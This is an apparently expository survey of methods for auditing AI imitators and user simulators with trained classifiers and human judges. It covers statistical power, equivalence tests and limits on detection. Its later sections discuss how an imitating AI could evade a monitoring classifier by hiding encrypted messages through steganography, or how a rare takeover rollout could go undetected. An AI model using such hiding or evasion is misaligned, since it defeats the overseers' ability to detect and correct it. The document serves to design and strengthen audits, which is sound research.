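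A withheld classifier adds little if it misses the same flaws as the open one. The auditor can test for this by training a small imitator against the open classifier, then measuring how well the withheld one detects the imitator's remaining flaws.

The held-out demonstrations should come from people who appear nowhere else in the project, and each batch should be used for only one audit. Splitting a fixed supply across several audits makes each one less sensitive. With 2,500 held-out demonstrations and as many rollouts, a single audit can detect an advantage of 0.018 with 80% power. If the auditor splits the demonstrations across five audits, each audit has 500 and can detect only an advantage of 0.039 or more.

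## What audits of human imitators have found

Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, ran one of the first such audits on Smart Reply, a Google system that suggests short replies to emails. They froze the system, then trained a new neural network to tell its replies from human ones, given the incoming message. The network was right about 62.5% of the time, which puts TV at roughly 0.25 or more. About 100 held-out replies are enough to detect an advantage that large with 80% power. The network relied partly on length and also detected Smart Reply's overuse of stock phrases such as "Thank you". People had already noticed both faults. The recording did not fix the length of replies, so the difference in length was a real flaw in Smart Reply, not an artefact.

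In *Navigation Turing Test*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) studied behaviour rather than text. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to navigate a 3D video game, and human judges watched videos of agents and human players and decided which looked more human. The researchers also trained six kinds of classifier to tell agents from humans, using the players' true identities as labels. The best classifiers did this very accurately, but they could not reliably predict which of two agents the judges would find more human-like. The agents were trained to reach a target, not to imitate people, so it is unsurprising that classifiers could detect them. The mismatch between the classifiers and the judges is the more useful result, and later work has found it again.

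Much of the recent work audits *user simulators*, language models that play the human side of a conversation. Developers use them to test or train chatbots without recruiting people. In these audits, a demonstration is a recorded conversation between a chatbot and a real user, and a rollout is a conversation between the same kind of chatbot and the simulator.

### Simulated shoppers

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. They built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions. The second also received, at every turn, the three human conversations most similar to the current one. The third was fine-tuned on the human conversations.

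They then fine-tuned a smaller Gemini model to tell human conversations from simulated ones, using all the human conversations and 3,549 from the three simulators, with a fifth of the data held out. The classifier was 99% accurate on the roughly 1,540 held-out conversations. A test of that size has 80% power to detect an advantage of about 0.03, far smaller than the one this classifier achieved. A much simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of words reached 92%.

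A Gemini model prompted to judge the conversations without training examples reached 57% accuracy. Since 54% of the conversations were human, always answering "human" would have done almost as well. An auditor using this judge would have concluded that the simulators were close to human, even though a trained classifier could recognise nearly all of their conversations.

Meshi and colleagues also trained classifiers on one simulator and tested them on another:

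| Simulator in training data | Simulator in test data | Accuracy | Simulated conversations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Prompted | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted | Fine-tuned | 47.6% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | Prompted | 97.8% | 96.4% |

The second row shows a null result for an imitator that another classifier detects every time. The classifier in that row had learned to recognise the prompted simulator's obvious habits, and it labelled 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. Auditors therefore have to train the classifier on rollouts from the imitator they are auditing. A ready-made detector of AI-written text, or a classifier trained for an earlier version of the imitator, can fail completely.

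A classifier with near-perfect accuracy can't rank imitators. On average, the main classifier gave simulated conversations a 0.4% probability of being human, whichever simulator produced them. Yet the two simulators that used human data came much closer to people than the others did on most individual measures, such as the number of turns and how often the shopper rejected a recommendation. Statistical tests still found differences between these simulators and people on most measures, but separate groups of human participants were statistically indistinguishable from each other. This negative control makes it unlikely that ordinary variation between people explains the gap.

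The two data-driven simulators also did better in a new situation. The researchers had built a second, deliberately unhelpful shopping assistant, which was used in about a fifth of the human conversations. When simulators given only human data from the good assistant were tested with the bad one, they showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The prompted simulator adapted less. An accuracy of 99% does not reflect any of this progress.

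### Simulated users of a mental health chatbot

A harder case for the classifier comes from a simulator whose developers trained it to avoid detection. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, simulated people who use Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. They started by fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion parameters on as many as 160,000 real sessions. Then they repeated the following steps three times:

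1. Generate sessions with the current simulator.
2. Train a discriminator to tell these sessions from real ones. It gives a probability after every message from the user.
3. In each simulated session, find the two messages that did most to make the session look simulated.
4. Sample eight alternatives to each of these messages, and train the simulator to prefer the one that looks most real to the discriminator.

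Each discriminator trained only on sessions from the latest version of the simulator, so it was a fresh classifier for that version before it was used to train the next one. The training conditions were the same each time, with 1,600 sessions for training and 400 for testing, so the accuracies are comparable across versions. However, the simulator had already trained against earlier discriminators of the same design, and a different kind of classifier might find flaws that this design repeatedly misses.

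The discriminators became much less accurate over the three rounds, but they remained well above chance. For two of the refined versions, accuracy depended on how much of the session the discriminator had read:

| Turn | Accuracy, one version | Accuracy, another version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| 25 | 87.4% | 90.1% |
| Overall | 76.5% | 74.0% |

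An audit of opening messages alone would not have detected a difference. With 400 sessions, the accuracies on those messages correspond to 211 and 215 correct answers, with p-values of about 0.15 and 0.07. By turn 10 the difference is clear. Zhu and colleagues attribute the discriminator's success to patterns that develop over a conversation, such as repeated phrases and unnatural changes of topic. These real data show the same effect as the toll plaza example.

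The results for turn 25 need some caution because not every session lasts that long. Other statistics from Zhu and colleagues imply that the smaller class made up at most about a third of the remaining sessions for the first version and 42% for the second, so always guessing the larger class would score well above 50%. The Matthews correlation, which is zero for uninformative guesses even when the classes are unequal, still rises from below 0.1 at turn 1 to 0.69 and 0.79 at turn 25, so class imbalance doesn't explain the trend.

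An overall accuracy of 74% implies a TV of nearly 0.5 between real and simulated sessions. The TV could be higher, since 1,600 sessions is not much training data for this task. If a later version had brought accuracy down to chance, the test could still have missed small differences. With 400 held-out sessions, the power formula gives 80% power only for an advantage of about 6 percentage points or more, so the test would often have failed to detect a true accuracy of 55%.

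Rare behaviour is a bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues chose mental health partly because real sessions contain rare but critical events, such as a user expressing a crisis. Suppose the simulator sometimes did something no real user does. With about 200 simulated sessions in the test set, even a classifier that flags only this behaviour reaches 80% power only if the behaviour appears in at least about 3.4% of simulated sessions.

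### Classifiers compared with human judges

Zhu and colleagues also asked people to tell the difference. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had two minutes to pick the real one. They learned the right answer after each pair. Each annotator judged 25 pairs for each version of the simulator, which makes 100 judgements per version:

| Simulator | Real session correctly identified |
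|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 67% |
| After one round | 64% |
| After two rounds | 56% |
| After three rounds | 55% |

The 95% interval for the last figure is about 45% to 65%, so these judges may have been guessing, or they may have done about as well as they did with the original simulator. The classifiers did much better than the annotators on the refined versions whose accuracies appear above, even though the classifiers' task was harder. A judge who compares two sessions can pick whichever looks more human, even if both look odd, while the classifier has to label each session on its own. The success rate in pairs corresponds to an AUC, which is usually higher than accuracy on single sessions.

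Practice probably explains part of the gap between the annotators and the classifiers. The annotators saw at most 100 pairs with feedback, while each classifier trained on 1,600 labelled sessions. In the shopping study, training examples raised a language model's score from 57% to 99%, so the human figures don't establish a limit on what people could learn to detect.

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who chat with merchants on a mobile app, using 8,040 real sessions for training and 3,866 for testing. The merchant's AI assistant tries to get the customer's contact details, which counts as a conversion. The simulator is first fine-tuned on real dialogues, then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for ending at the same level of interest as the real customer and for passing through similar levels on the way.

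Annotators saw a real and a simulated dialogue with the same customer profile and picked the one they thought was human. Across 500 pairs, they were right 49.5% of the time for TRACER and 61.8% for the version without reinforcement learning. For ordinary language models told to play a customer, they were right more than 98% of the time. If the 500 judgements are independent, the 95% interval for TRACER is about 45% to 54%, and the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting better-than-chance performance if the judges' true success rate was about 55.6%.

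Chen and colleagues describe this as human-level indistinguishability. That is true of these judges, but the version without reinforcement learning shows how much such judges can overlook. Real customers converted in 51.24% of test sessions, and this simulator converted in only 12.2%. Consider a very crude rule for picking the human dialogue: choose the one in which the customer converted, and toss a coin if both or neither did. Its expected success rate is

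$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.512 - 0.122) = 69.5\%.$$

The judges read the whole dialogues and scored 61.8%. They apparently focused on whether each customer sounded human, but the strongest evidence was how often customers said yes, which can't be estimated from one pair of dialogues. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled sessions would learn that rate easily.

TRACER converts in 50.5% of sessions, so the crude rule no longer works. But its reinforcement learning rewarded matching the real customer's final level of interest, which is close to training on the conversion rate. Agreement on that rate is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on something the developers had not optimised. A new classifier trained on TRACER's sessions would be a much harder test than the annotators were.

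The same power calculation applies to classifiers and judges, since each answer is right or wrong and guessing is right half the time:

| Comparison | Held-out conversations or pairs | Result | Smallest advantage detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvApparel simulators, trained classifier | about 1,540 | 99% | 0.03 |
| DIAL, refined versions, trained classifier | 400 | 74.0% and 76.5% | 0.06 |
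| DIAL, final version, people | 100 | 55% | 0.12 |
| TRACER, people | 500 | 49.5% | 0.06 |

One advantage of human judges is that they can explain what gave a simulator away. Annotators in the TRACER study marked their reasons. They found that the ordinary language models made almost none of the small mistakes people make, structured their messages too neatly, packed in too much information and cooperated too readily. In about 40% of cases, the models also did something out of character. An auditor needs these details to decide whether the difference matters, and an accuracy figure doesn't include them.

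People also have knowledge that a classifier must learn from the samples, which helped readers notice the irrelevant replies that Li and colleagues' evaluator often missed. A person may recognise a bizarre session the first time it appears, whereas a classifier usually needs several examples to learn what to flag. The two work well together because the classifier can rank thousands of held-out episodes and people can read the ones it scores as most typical of the imitator. Those readers shouldn't know which episodes are rollouts, or they will find something strange in every rollout.

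### Resembling people and producing the same outcomes

Developers of user simulators usually want to predict how well a chatbot will perform with real people. A simulator could do this well even if its punctuation made it fail every classifier test, and sounding perfectly human doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

The TV bound also applies to the chatbot's success rate, but when the classifier is 99% accurate, TV is at least about 0.98, so the bound allows almost any success rate. The auditor then has to measure the outcomes directly.

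Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared simulators with people using 483 recorded episodes in which people worked through airline and retail tasks with an AI agent. They reran the tasks with several simulators in place of the people. They assessed resemblance with measures from earlier work, including a classifier of behavioural features and a Turing test judged by a language model. They also checked whether the agent succeeded about as often with the simulators as with people, whether it succeeded in the same episodes, and whether its failures had the same causes.

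The simulators ranked differently on resemblance than on reproducing outcomes. Kantharuban and Mueller's own simulator, CUE, reproduced outcomes better than the other methods that give a language model a persona, but it was only competitive on resemblance. They point out that a fluent simulator can still abandon its goal, cooperate too much, or fail to provoke the errors that the agent makes with real users.

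Even the measures of resemblance disagreed. PPol, a competing method, searches for persona-writing programs that make simulated users more realistic, and it describes their behaviour with the same list of features that the classifier uses. Here are the scores of PPol and CUE with two underlying language models:

| Underlying model | Simulator | Classifier score (higher is better) | Turing test score (lower is better) |
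|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Mini | PPol | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | CUE | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | PPol | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | CUE | 0.57 | 0.14 |

With Gemini, PPol leads by a wide margin on the classifier but trails slightly on the Turing test. Kantharuban and Mueller conclude that the classifier is biased in PPol's favour. PPol did win the Turing test with GPT 5.4 Mini, so some of its realism is genuine, but its classifier score can't show how much. Like a training discriminator, a newly trained classifier can be compromised if the imitator's developers optimised the features it takes as input.

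DIAL's results are more encouraging. For each of 14 chatbots, Zhu and colleagues measured how often its messages had problems, such as unempathetic responses or circular conversations, with simulated users and with real ones. The correlation between the two rates was 0.53 before the simulator was refined, and 0.69, 0.82 and 0.78 after one, two and three rounds of refinement. The refined simulators were more like real users and better predicted the chatbots' problem rates with real users, even though a classifier could still recognise these simulators most of the time.

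However, these correlations are based on only fourteen chatbots. The approximate 95% interval is 0.51 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.82 and 0 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.53, so the improvement is less certain than it appears. The measurement of problems is also noisy. A language model identified them, and a human annotator who checked its work on 100 sessions agreed with only 45% of the problems it had flagged.

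Zhu and colleagues also used the unrefined simulator to replay a real experiment, in which an attempt to reduce these problems had backfired. They describe the direction of change as consistent for all three chatbots tested, but their own figures don't support this:

| Chatbot | Change in problem rate, simulated users | Change in problem rate, real users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65% to 3.25% | 2.71% to 3.56% |
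| B | 2.42% to 2.87% | 2.32% to 2.64% |
| C | 1.78% to 2.13% | 1.54% to 1.42% |

For the third chatbot, the simulator showed a statistically significant increase while the rate with real users fell slightly. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51), so it doesn't prove the simulator wrong. The experiment supports the simulator clearly for the first chatbot and only weakly for the second.

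Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, train assistants by reinforcement learning against different simulators, keep everything else the same, and judge each simulator by how well its assistant then performs with real people. This is what matters to a developer who wants a simulator for training. The test is expensive because every simulator requires a new assistant and new human participants, and it doesn't measure simulator behaviour that had no effect on the assistant's training.

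### Decisions with real money at stake

The human sample in many of these studies consists of people paid to pursue an assigned goal. The shoppers in the ConvApparel study had tasks such as finding footwear, and were not spending their own money. If the imitator is supposed to match real customers, paid participants are the wrong $P$, because the imitator could match them perfectly and still never lose interest the way a real customer does.

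Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the real history and the parent's profile and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another language model then labelled both the real and the simulated message as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4).

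On average, the simulated messages were closer to a purchase than the real ones. Among customers who did not buy, the share of resisting messages fell from 25.1% in the real messages to 13.5% in the simulated ones, while the share of considering messages rose from 21.9% to 40.1%. Where a real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulator might ask about the price. The average excess was 0.40 stages for non-buyers and only 0.09 for buyers. But the small average for buyers obscures a rise in considering messages from 33.7% to 46.6%, so Chen's conclusion that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly is too generous.

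The natural remedy is to tell the simulator that it may be uninterested, curt or impatient. Doing so lowered the excess to 0.10 for non-buyers and moved it to −0.19 for buyers, but the gap between the groups barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen takes this as proof that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, and that prompting can't fix the problem.

Even a perfect imitator can show such a gap, so this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that, after some identical history, half of all parents write "busy" (stage 0) and leave, and the other half ask about the price (stage 3) and later buy. A perfect imitator produces each message half the time, so its average stage is 1.5. That is 1.5 stages above the real non-buyers and 1.5 below the real buyers, which makes a gap of 3 stages even though $Q = P$. The gap arises because the real message contains information about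 the parent's eventual decision, while the imitator sees only the history.

The instructed simulator shows a smaller version of this pattern, slightly too interested when imitating non-buyers and slightly too uninterested when imitating buyers. Buyers made up about half of Chen's test sample but only 28% of the full data. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the full data gives an average excess of 0.31 stages before the instruction and 0.02 after it. On this measure, the instruction may have worked quite well. However, the average can be near zero because errors in opposite directions cancel, and the published figures don't show how much of the remaining gap a perfect imitator would also have. Chen found similar gaps with another simulator and another labelling model, but those checks don't address this problem.

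A fairer test would let the simulator finish each conversation, so it produces its own buyers and non-buyers. The auditor could then compare messages and outcomes jointly, for instance by giving a classifier the whole conversation and the final decision.

Another of Chen's comparisons, which doesn't sort customers by their eventual decision, is more convincing. After the sales agent made a pitch, 45.3% of real replies were at the considering stage, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A classifier that saw only the stage label and answered "imitator" whenever the label was "considering" would be about 65% accurate after pitches and 50.6% accurate after neutral questions. An audit made up mostly of neutral questions could easily miss the difference in replies to pitches. A sales agent trained against this simulator would encounter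 that difference constantly and learn that pitching works far better than it does.

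## What a failure to detect a difference shows

The safety argument for imitation requires an upper bound on total variation distance (TV). A classifier gives only a lower bound, and Michel and Näf point out that zero is always a valid lower bound. A classifier reduces each episode to a score, and the two distributions of scores can't be further apart than the two distributions of episodes. The score distributions can be much closer if the score leaves out whatever distinguishes the imitator from the human.

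Suppose a fresh classifier labels 5,020 of 10,000 held-out episodes correctly, an accuracy of 50.2%. The p-value is about 0.35, so the audit finds no statistically significant difference, which is called a *null result*. The standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, and adding 1.645 standard deviations to the measured accuracy gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 51.0% on this classifier's true accuracy. If $A$ is the set of episodes it labels "imitator", then $Q(A) - P(A)$ is at most about 0.02, at the same confidence level.

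That limits the difference in probability for one event, but TV is the maximum difference over all events. If the imitator always signals after a turn, no human driver ever does, and the classifier's input leaves out the indicators, then TV is 1, its largest possible value, and an accuracy of 50.2% is still what we would expect.

Lu and colleagues describe a learned classifier's advantage as the discrepancy that this classifier can detect. Yet their method for comparing road tests stops when it finds no significant shift, in effect treating the shift as negligible. That rule is reasonable when a mistake means a slightly biased comparison of two software versions, but much less so when it means releasing a dangerous imitator.

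### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary two-sample test retains the null hypothesis $P = Q$ unless the data provide enough evidence against it, so an auditor with a bad classifier or very little data will usually get a null result. Tolerance tests and equivalence tests use different null hypotheses.

A *tolerance test* allows for a small difference. Chen and Lei developed one for checking models that assign probabilities to labels. They draw labels from the model's probabilities and train a second classifier, the "distinguisher", to tell these from real labels. Because they don't expect any model to be perfect, their null hypothesis is that the best possible AUC exceeds one half by less than a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to a TV between 0.05 and 0.10. This addresses Friedman's complaint that with enough data a test will reject any imitator, but the null hypothesis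 is still that the model is close, so a failure to reject doesn't show that it is.

An *equivalence test* takes a difference of at least some chosen size as its null hypothesis, and the auditor has to reject that hypothesis before claiming closeness. Drug regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic medicine matches the original. (The name can mislead. Lam-Weil, Carpentier and Sriperumbudur (2019), in *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions*, give "equivalence testing" as a synonym for ordinary two-sample testing.)

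Here are the three tests applied to two possible accuracies on 10,000 held-out episodes:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Accuracy of 50.2% | Accuracy of 51.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $P = Q$ | Not rejected (p = 0.35) | Rejected (p = 0.0014) |
| Tolerance | TV is at most 0.02 | Not rejected | Not rejected (p = 0.16) |
| Equivalence | This classifier's true accuracy is at least 52% | Rejected (p = 0.0002) | Not rejected (p = 0.16) |

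Only the equivalence test with an accuracy of 50.2% shows closeness, and it shows that the classifier's accuracy is close to chance, not that TV is small. Changing its null hypothesis to "TV is at least 0.04" wouldn't make it a valid test of TV, because that hypothesis includes pairs of distributions that this classifier can't separate at all, and 50.2% is an ordinary result for those pairs. A test that rejected the hypothesis at that accuracy would regularly certify imitators that are far from human.

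Equivalence tests need about as much data as ordinary tests. If the classifier's true accuracy is 50%, an auditor needs about 62,000 held-out episodes for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 50.5%. A strict equivalence test also has to rule out accuracies well below 50%, because swapping a classifier's answers turns 48% accuracy into 52%. In the example, the lower limit is 49.4%, so the classifier passes this check too.

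### Covering a whole class of classifiers

The natural next step is to bound the accuracy of many classifiers at once. Chen and Lei relate their test to *outcome indistinguishability*, a notion from research on algorithmic fairness. Carried over to an audit, it requires that for every classifier in some class $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\bigl|\Pr_Q(\text{answer ``imitator''}) - \Pr_P(\text{answer ``imitator''})\bigr| \le \epsilon.$$

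Such a guarantee would be valuable because it would limit the extra probability of every catastrophe that at least one member of the class can recognise, even if nobody knew which one.

To establish it, the auditor needs enough data for the whole class. With one classifier, it is unlikely that bad luck on the held-out sample hides a high true accuracy. With a million classifiers, bad luck will probably hide it for some of them. For $M$ classifiers fixed in advance and $n$ held-out episodes, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that, with 95% confidence, no classifier's true accuracy exceeds its observed accuracy by more than

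$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 episodes, this margin is 0.012 for one classifier and only 0.029 for a million classifiers. But a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. By the same formula, keeping the margin at 0.029 for all of them takes about 13 billion held-out episodes. Networks usually generalise far better than this crude count suggests, but they aren't guaranteed to.

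The auditor also needs to know the highest accuracy that any member of the class achieves on the sample. If the class contains a million simple rules, a computer can find this by testing each one. Training a neural network gives no guarantee that the result is close to the best network in the class. Even for linear classifiers, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

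The shopping study by Meshi and colleagues shows how large the shortfall can be. The network that labelled nearly all of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human belonged to the same class as one that correctly labelled them all as simulated. It failed because it was trained on the wrong data, but too little data or a bad learning rate could have the same effect.

Using only simple rules avoids this problem but gives up much of TV's appeal, which was that nobody had to list the catastrophes in advance. For listed events, counting works better than classification and requires no demonstrations. If none of a million listed events occurs in 5,000 rollouts, the auditor can be 95% confident that all of them have rates below 0.34%. If only one event is listed, the limit is 0.06%.

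### When the sample lacks the information

A better test might not help, because the sample may not contain enough information for any test to detect the difference. Suppose a human is equally likely to produce any of $10^{12}$ episodes, while the imitator produces only a random half of them, each with equal probability. Call the half it never produces $A$. Then $P(A) = 1/2$ and $Q(A) = 0$, so TV is 1/2, and a classifier that labeled episodes in $A$ as human and all others as imitator would be 75% accurate.

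If an auditor collects 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 rollouts, and all 20,000 episodes are different, the auditor can't tell this imitator from a perfect one. Because the imitator's half was chosen at random, an audit of it is equally likely to produce any labelled list of 20,000 different episodes, and the same is true of an audit of a perfect imitator.

A test can distinguish the rollouts from the demonstrations only by using repeated episodes. The rollouts come from a smaller set, so they repeat twice as often as the demonstrations do. But the probability of even one repeat among the 20,000 episodes is about 1 in 4,000, so a test with a false positive rate of 5% has a power of at most about 5.03%, whatever classifier or statistic it uses.

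Lam-Weil and colleagues summarise what theorists know about the general problem. Suppose there are $d$ possible outcomes, and let $\rho = 2\,\mathrm{TV}$. To tell two unknown distributions at this distance from two identical ones, in the worst case, the size of each sample has to be about

$$\max\left(\frac{d^{2/3}}{\rho^{4/3}},\; \frac{d^{1/2}}{\rho^{2}}\right),$$

up to a constant factor. If the auditor knows one of the distributions exactly, $d^{1/2}/\rho^2$ is enough. With the constant set to 1, the formulas give:

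| Possible episodes | Human distribution known, TV = 0.5 | Both unknown, TV = 0.5 | Both unknown, TV = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 215,000 |
| $10^9$ | 32,000 | 1 million | 22 million |
| $10^{12}$ | 1 million | 100 million | 2.2 billion |

Not knowing the human distribution makes the problem harder because some human episodes may be common. Common episodes produce many repeats, which make the informative repeats harder to detect. The uniform distribution in the random-half example is the worst case when the auditor knows one of the distributions, but because of these extra repeats it is not the worst case when both are unknown.

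These numbers can't be improved much, because the simple counting classifier of Gerber and colleagues already comes within a constant factor of the minimum sample size for two-sample testing. The table covers distinguishing a given TV from a TV of exactly zero. To establish an upper bound, the auditor must distinguish the given TV from one that is merely small, which is harder and takes a number of samples almost proportional to $d$.

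There are far more possible episodes than this in practice. A drive with 1,000 steps and two options at each step can go in about $10^{301}$ ways. Audits can work only because behaviour has structure, so a classifier trained on some examples of late braking can recognise new ones. The number of episodes needed also depends on the shape of the distributions, as Lam-Weil and colleagues stress, and is much smaller when a few outcomes account for most of the probability. If an auditor sorts whole drives into 100 types, the formula gives about 1,000 episodes per sample at a TV of 0.05, but the test then can't detect any difference within a type.

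The imitator in the random-half example never does anything that a human wouldn't do, and no event is more than twice as probable under the imitator as under the human, so it does very well on safety despite a TV of 1/2. If we swap the roles, so that humans use a random half and the imitator uses everything, half of the imitator's episodes are ones that no human would produce, and the difference is equally hard to detect. But actual catastrophes, such as crashes, have a pattern rather than being scattered at random over all possible behaviour, and a classifier can learn a pattern if it gets enough examples.

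### When the computation is too hard

Sometimes the sample contains the information, but no practical classifier can extract it. Suppose humans make a million left-or-right choices per episode by tossing coins, and the imitator makes them with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. If the seed has 256 bits, the imitator can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible sequences, so TV is practically 1.

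A computer with unlimited time could try every seed and recognise a rollout from a single episode, but if the generator is cryptographically secure, no classifier that runs in a practical amount of time can do noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers call two such distributions *computationally indistinguishable*.

Imitators commonly differ from humans in ways that no practical classifier can detect. For example, almost every imitator that samples its actions uses a pseudorandom generator, and people don't generally consider that dangerous. Computational indistinguishability would be enough for most safety purposes. If a practical program can recognise a catastrophe from the record of an episode, that program is itself a practical classifier, so the catastrophe can't be noticeably more common under the imitator than under the human. The exceptions are harms that no such program can recognise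 from the record, because they depend on a secret or happen after the recording ends.

But a null result doesn't establish computational indistinguishability either. It shows that the auditor's classifiers failed, and other practical classifiers might succeed.

### The argument from steganography

Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, produces the kind of difference that depends on a secret. It came up early in discussions of safe imitation. *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed an AI that solves problems while trying to look human to a second AI with more computing power. The post's author expected the second AI to notice any hidden trick.

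A commenter objected that the first AI could encrypt a message with somebody's public key, which is published and lets anyone encrypt messages but not decrypt them. The second AI would then need exponentially more computing power, not just somewhat more. The post's author replied that an AI which asked to use encryption would give itself away. The commenter answered with a scenario in which the AI never has to ask. It finds the public key of a man named Bob on the internet and hides an encrypted message to him in the least significant bits of an image. Bob suspects that the image may contain stock tips for him and tries his private key on it. The post's author thought this very unlikely, and pointed out that those bits are not uniformly random in real images, so a statistical test could detect the change.

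Another comment concluded that, in general, changing a distribution in an important way is computationally easier than detecting the change, because an attacker has to choose only one change while a detector has to consider every possible one. The commenter was almost certainly Paul Christiano, since a follow-up post, *A possible training procedure for human imitators*, credits the point to "Paul", and another participant had linked Christiano's essay on mimicry in the thread.

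The same comment added that this doesn't seem directly relevant to pure imitation. In the original proposal, the AI also has its own goal of solving the problem. If developers instead train it only to imitate the humans who succeeded, it gains nothing by hiding a message.

Cryptography supports the first half of the argument. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) gives a method for hiding a message in a language model's replies so that nobody without the key can distinguish them from the model's ordinary replies. The objection about non-random bits in images doesn't apply, because the method uses randomness already in the model's output.

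That result covers changes that someone designed to be hidden. An accidental flaw has no particular reason to resemble an encrypted message. A classifier also doesn't have to consider every possible change separately, since training can lead it to whichever difference is present. The asymmetry is therefore much weaker for accidental flaws than for changes an adversary chooses.

The comparison is also with the model's own ordinary output, not human behaviour. According to Scientific American, human-made content is too unpredictable for perfectly secure hiding, while AI output follows better-defined rules. Christian Schroeder de Witt, who worked on an AI program that hides messages in chat, told the magazine that observers might still notice that an AI wrote the text. In an audit, a classifier could detect such an imitator by faults its output has even without a hidden message. If the output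 had no such faults, hiding a message in it would not create any that a classifier could find.

Yudkowsky (2016), another AI safety researcher, discussed the same question on Arbital. He warned against counting on a solution before anyone has found it, but he called the approach promising and took some hope from the success of generative adversarial networks. The suggestion under discussion was that a powerful distinguisher would probably find it easy to detect an important difference. But an important difference can be rare. If an imitator seizes control in one rollout out of 10,000, a classifier may never receive an example to learn from.

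### Does imitation training supply a motive?

Training purely on imitation creates no incentive for hidden changes, because a perfect imitator already gets the best possible score and a secret message can't improve it. This holds only if imitation is the whole objective. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards results, and the imitator can then earn more reward through behaviour that no human shows. Hidden changes can also come from someone who tampers with the training data for their own reasons.

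An unrewarded deviation can also survive because training hardly penalises it. *A possible training procedure for human imitators* proposes to do without a discriminator. The imitator predicts the next bit of what a human produced, and training rewards accurate probabilities. To act, it samples from its own predictions. A common score for such predictions is the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to what the human actually did. If the imitator spends a share $e$ of its probability on episodes that no human produces and otherwise matches people perfectly, its log loss per episode rises by

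$$-\ln(1-e) \approx e.$$

For a deviation in one rollout out of 1,000, the increase is 0.001. Ordinary human unpredictability may account for hundreds of units in a long episode, so the training signal against the deviation is tiny. In his comment, Christiano briefly concedes that there are subtler reasons to care about bad behaviour that training neither rewards nor penalises.

The log loss looks at first like a way to get the missing upper bound. If an imitator's expected log loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by $g$ per episode, then a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

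$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{g/2}.$$

This holds for every event, including those that no classifier could recognise, as long as the imitator samples from the probabilities it reports. But the lowest achievable loss is the unpredictability of the humans themselves, and nobody knows what it is. If the measured loss is 500 per episode, all of it could be human unpredictability, or 490 could be human unpredictability and 10 the imitator's error. To show that TV is at most 0.1, the auditor would have to know the human part to within 0.02. Estimating it from samples without further assumptions is limited by the same shortage of repeats as before.

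The post concedes that predicting a human bit by bit may be computationally harder than producing something that looks human. It suggests making the task easier by letting the imitator first generate hidden intermediate data, such as a sentence's grammatical structure, and then derive the text from it. A commenter compared this approach to variational autoencoders, a standard type of generative model, and asked whether it might have its own steganography problem, a question the thread did not resolve.

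### What a null result is worth

None of this makes a null result worthless. It can be strong evidence against a particular deviation if the audit would probably have detected that deviation. By Bayes' rule, a null result multiplies the odds of the deviation, relative to no difference at all, by

$$\frac{1 - \text{power}}{1 - \text{false positive rate}}.$$

The numerator is the probability of a null result if the deviation exists, and the denominator is the same probability if $P = Q$. Suppose that before the audit, the auditor gives the deviation a probability of 20% and considers no other difference. At a false positive rate of 5%, a null result changes this as follows:

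| Power against the deviation | Factor | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 11.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.21 | 5.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3% |

If an audit has a power of 0.06 against a deviation, a null result is almost no evidence that the deviation is absent. If the power is 0.90, a null result reduces the odds of the deviation by a factor of roughly ten. The same audit can have both powers against different deviations, so how reassuring a null result is depends on the deviation.

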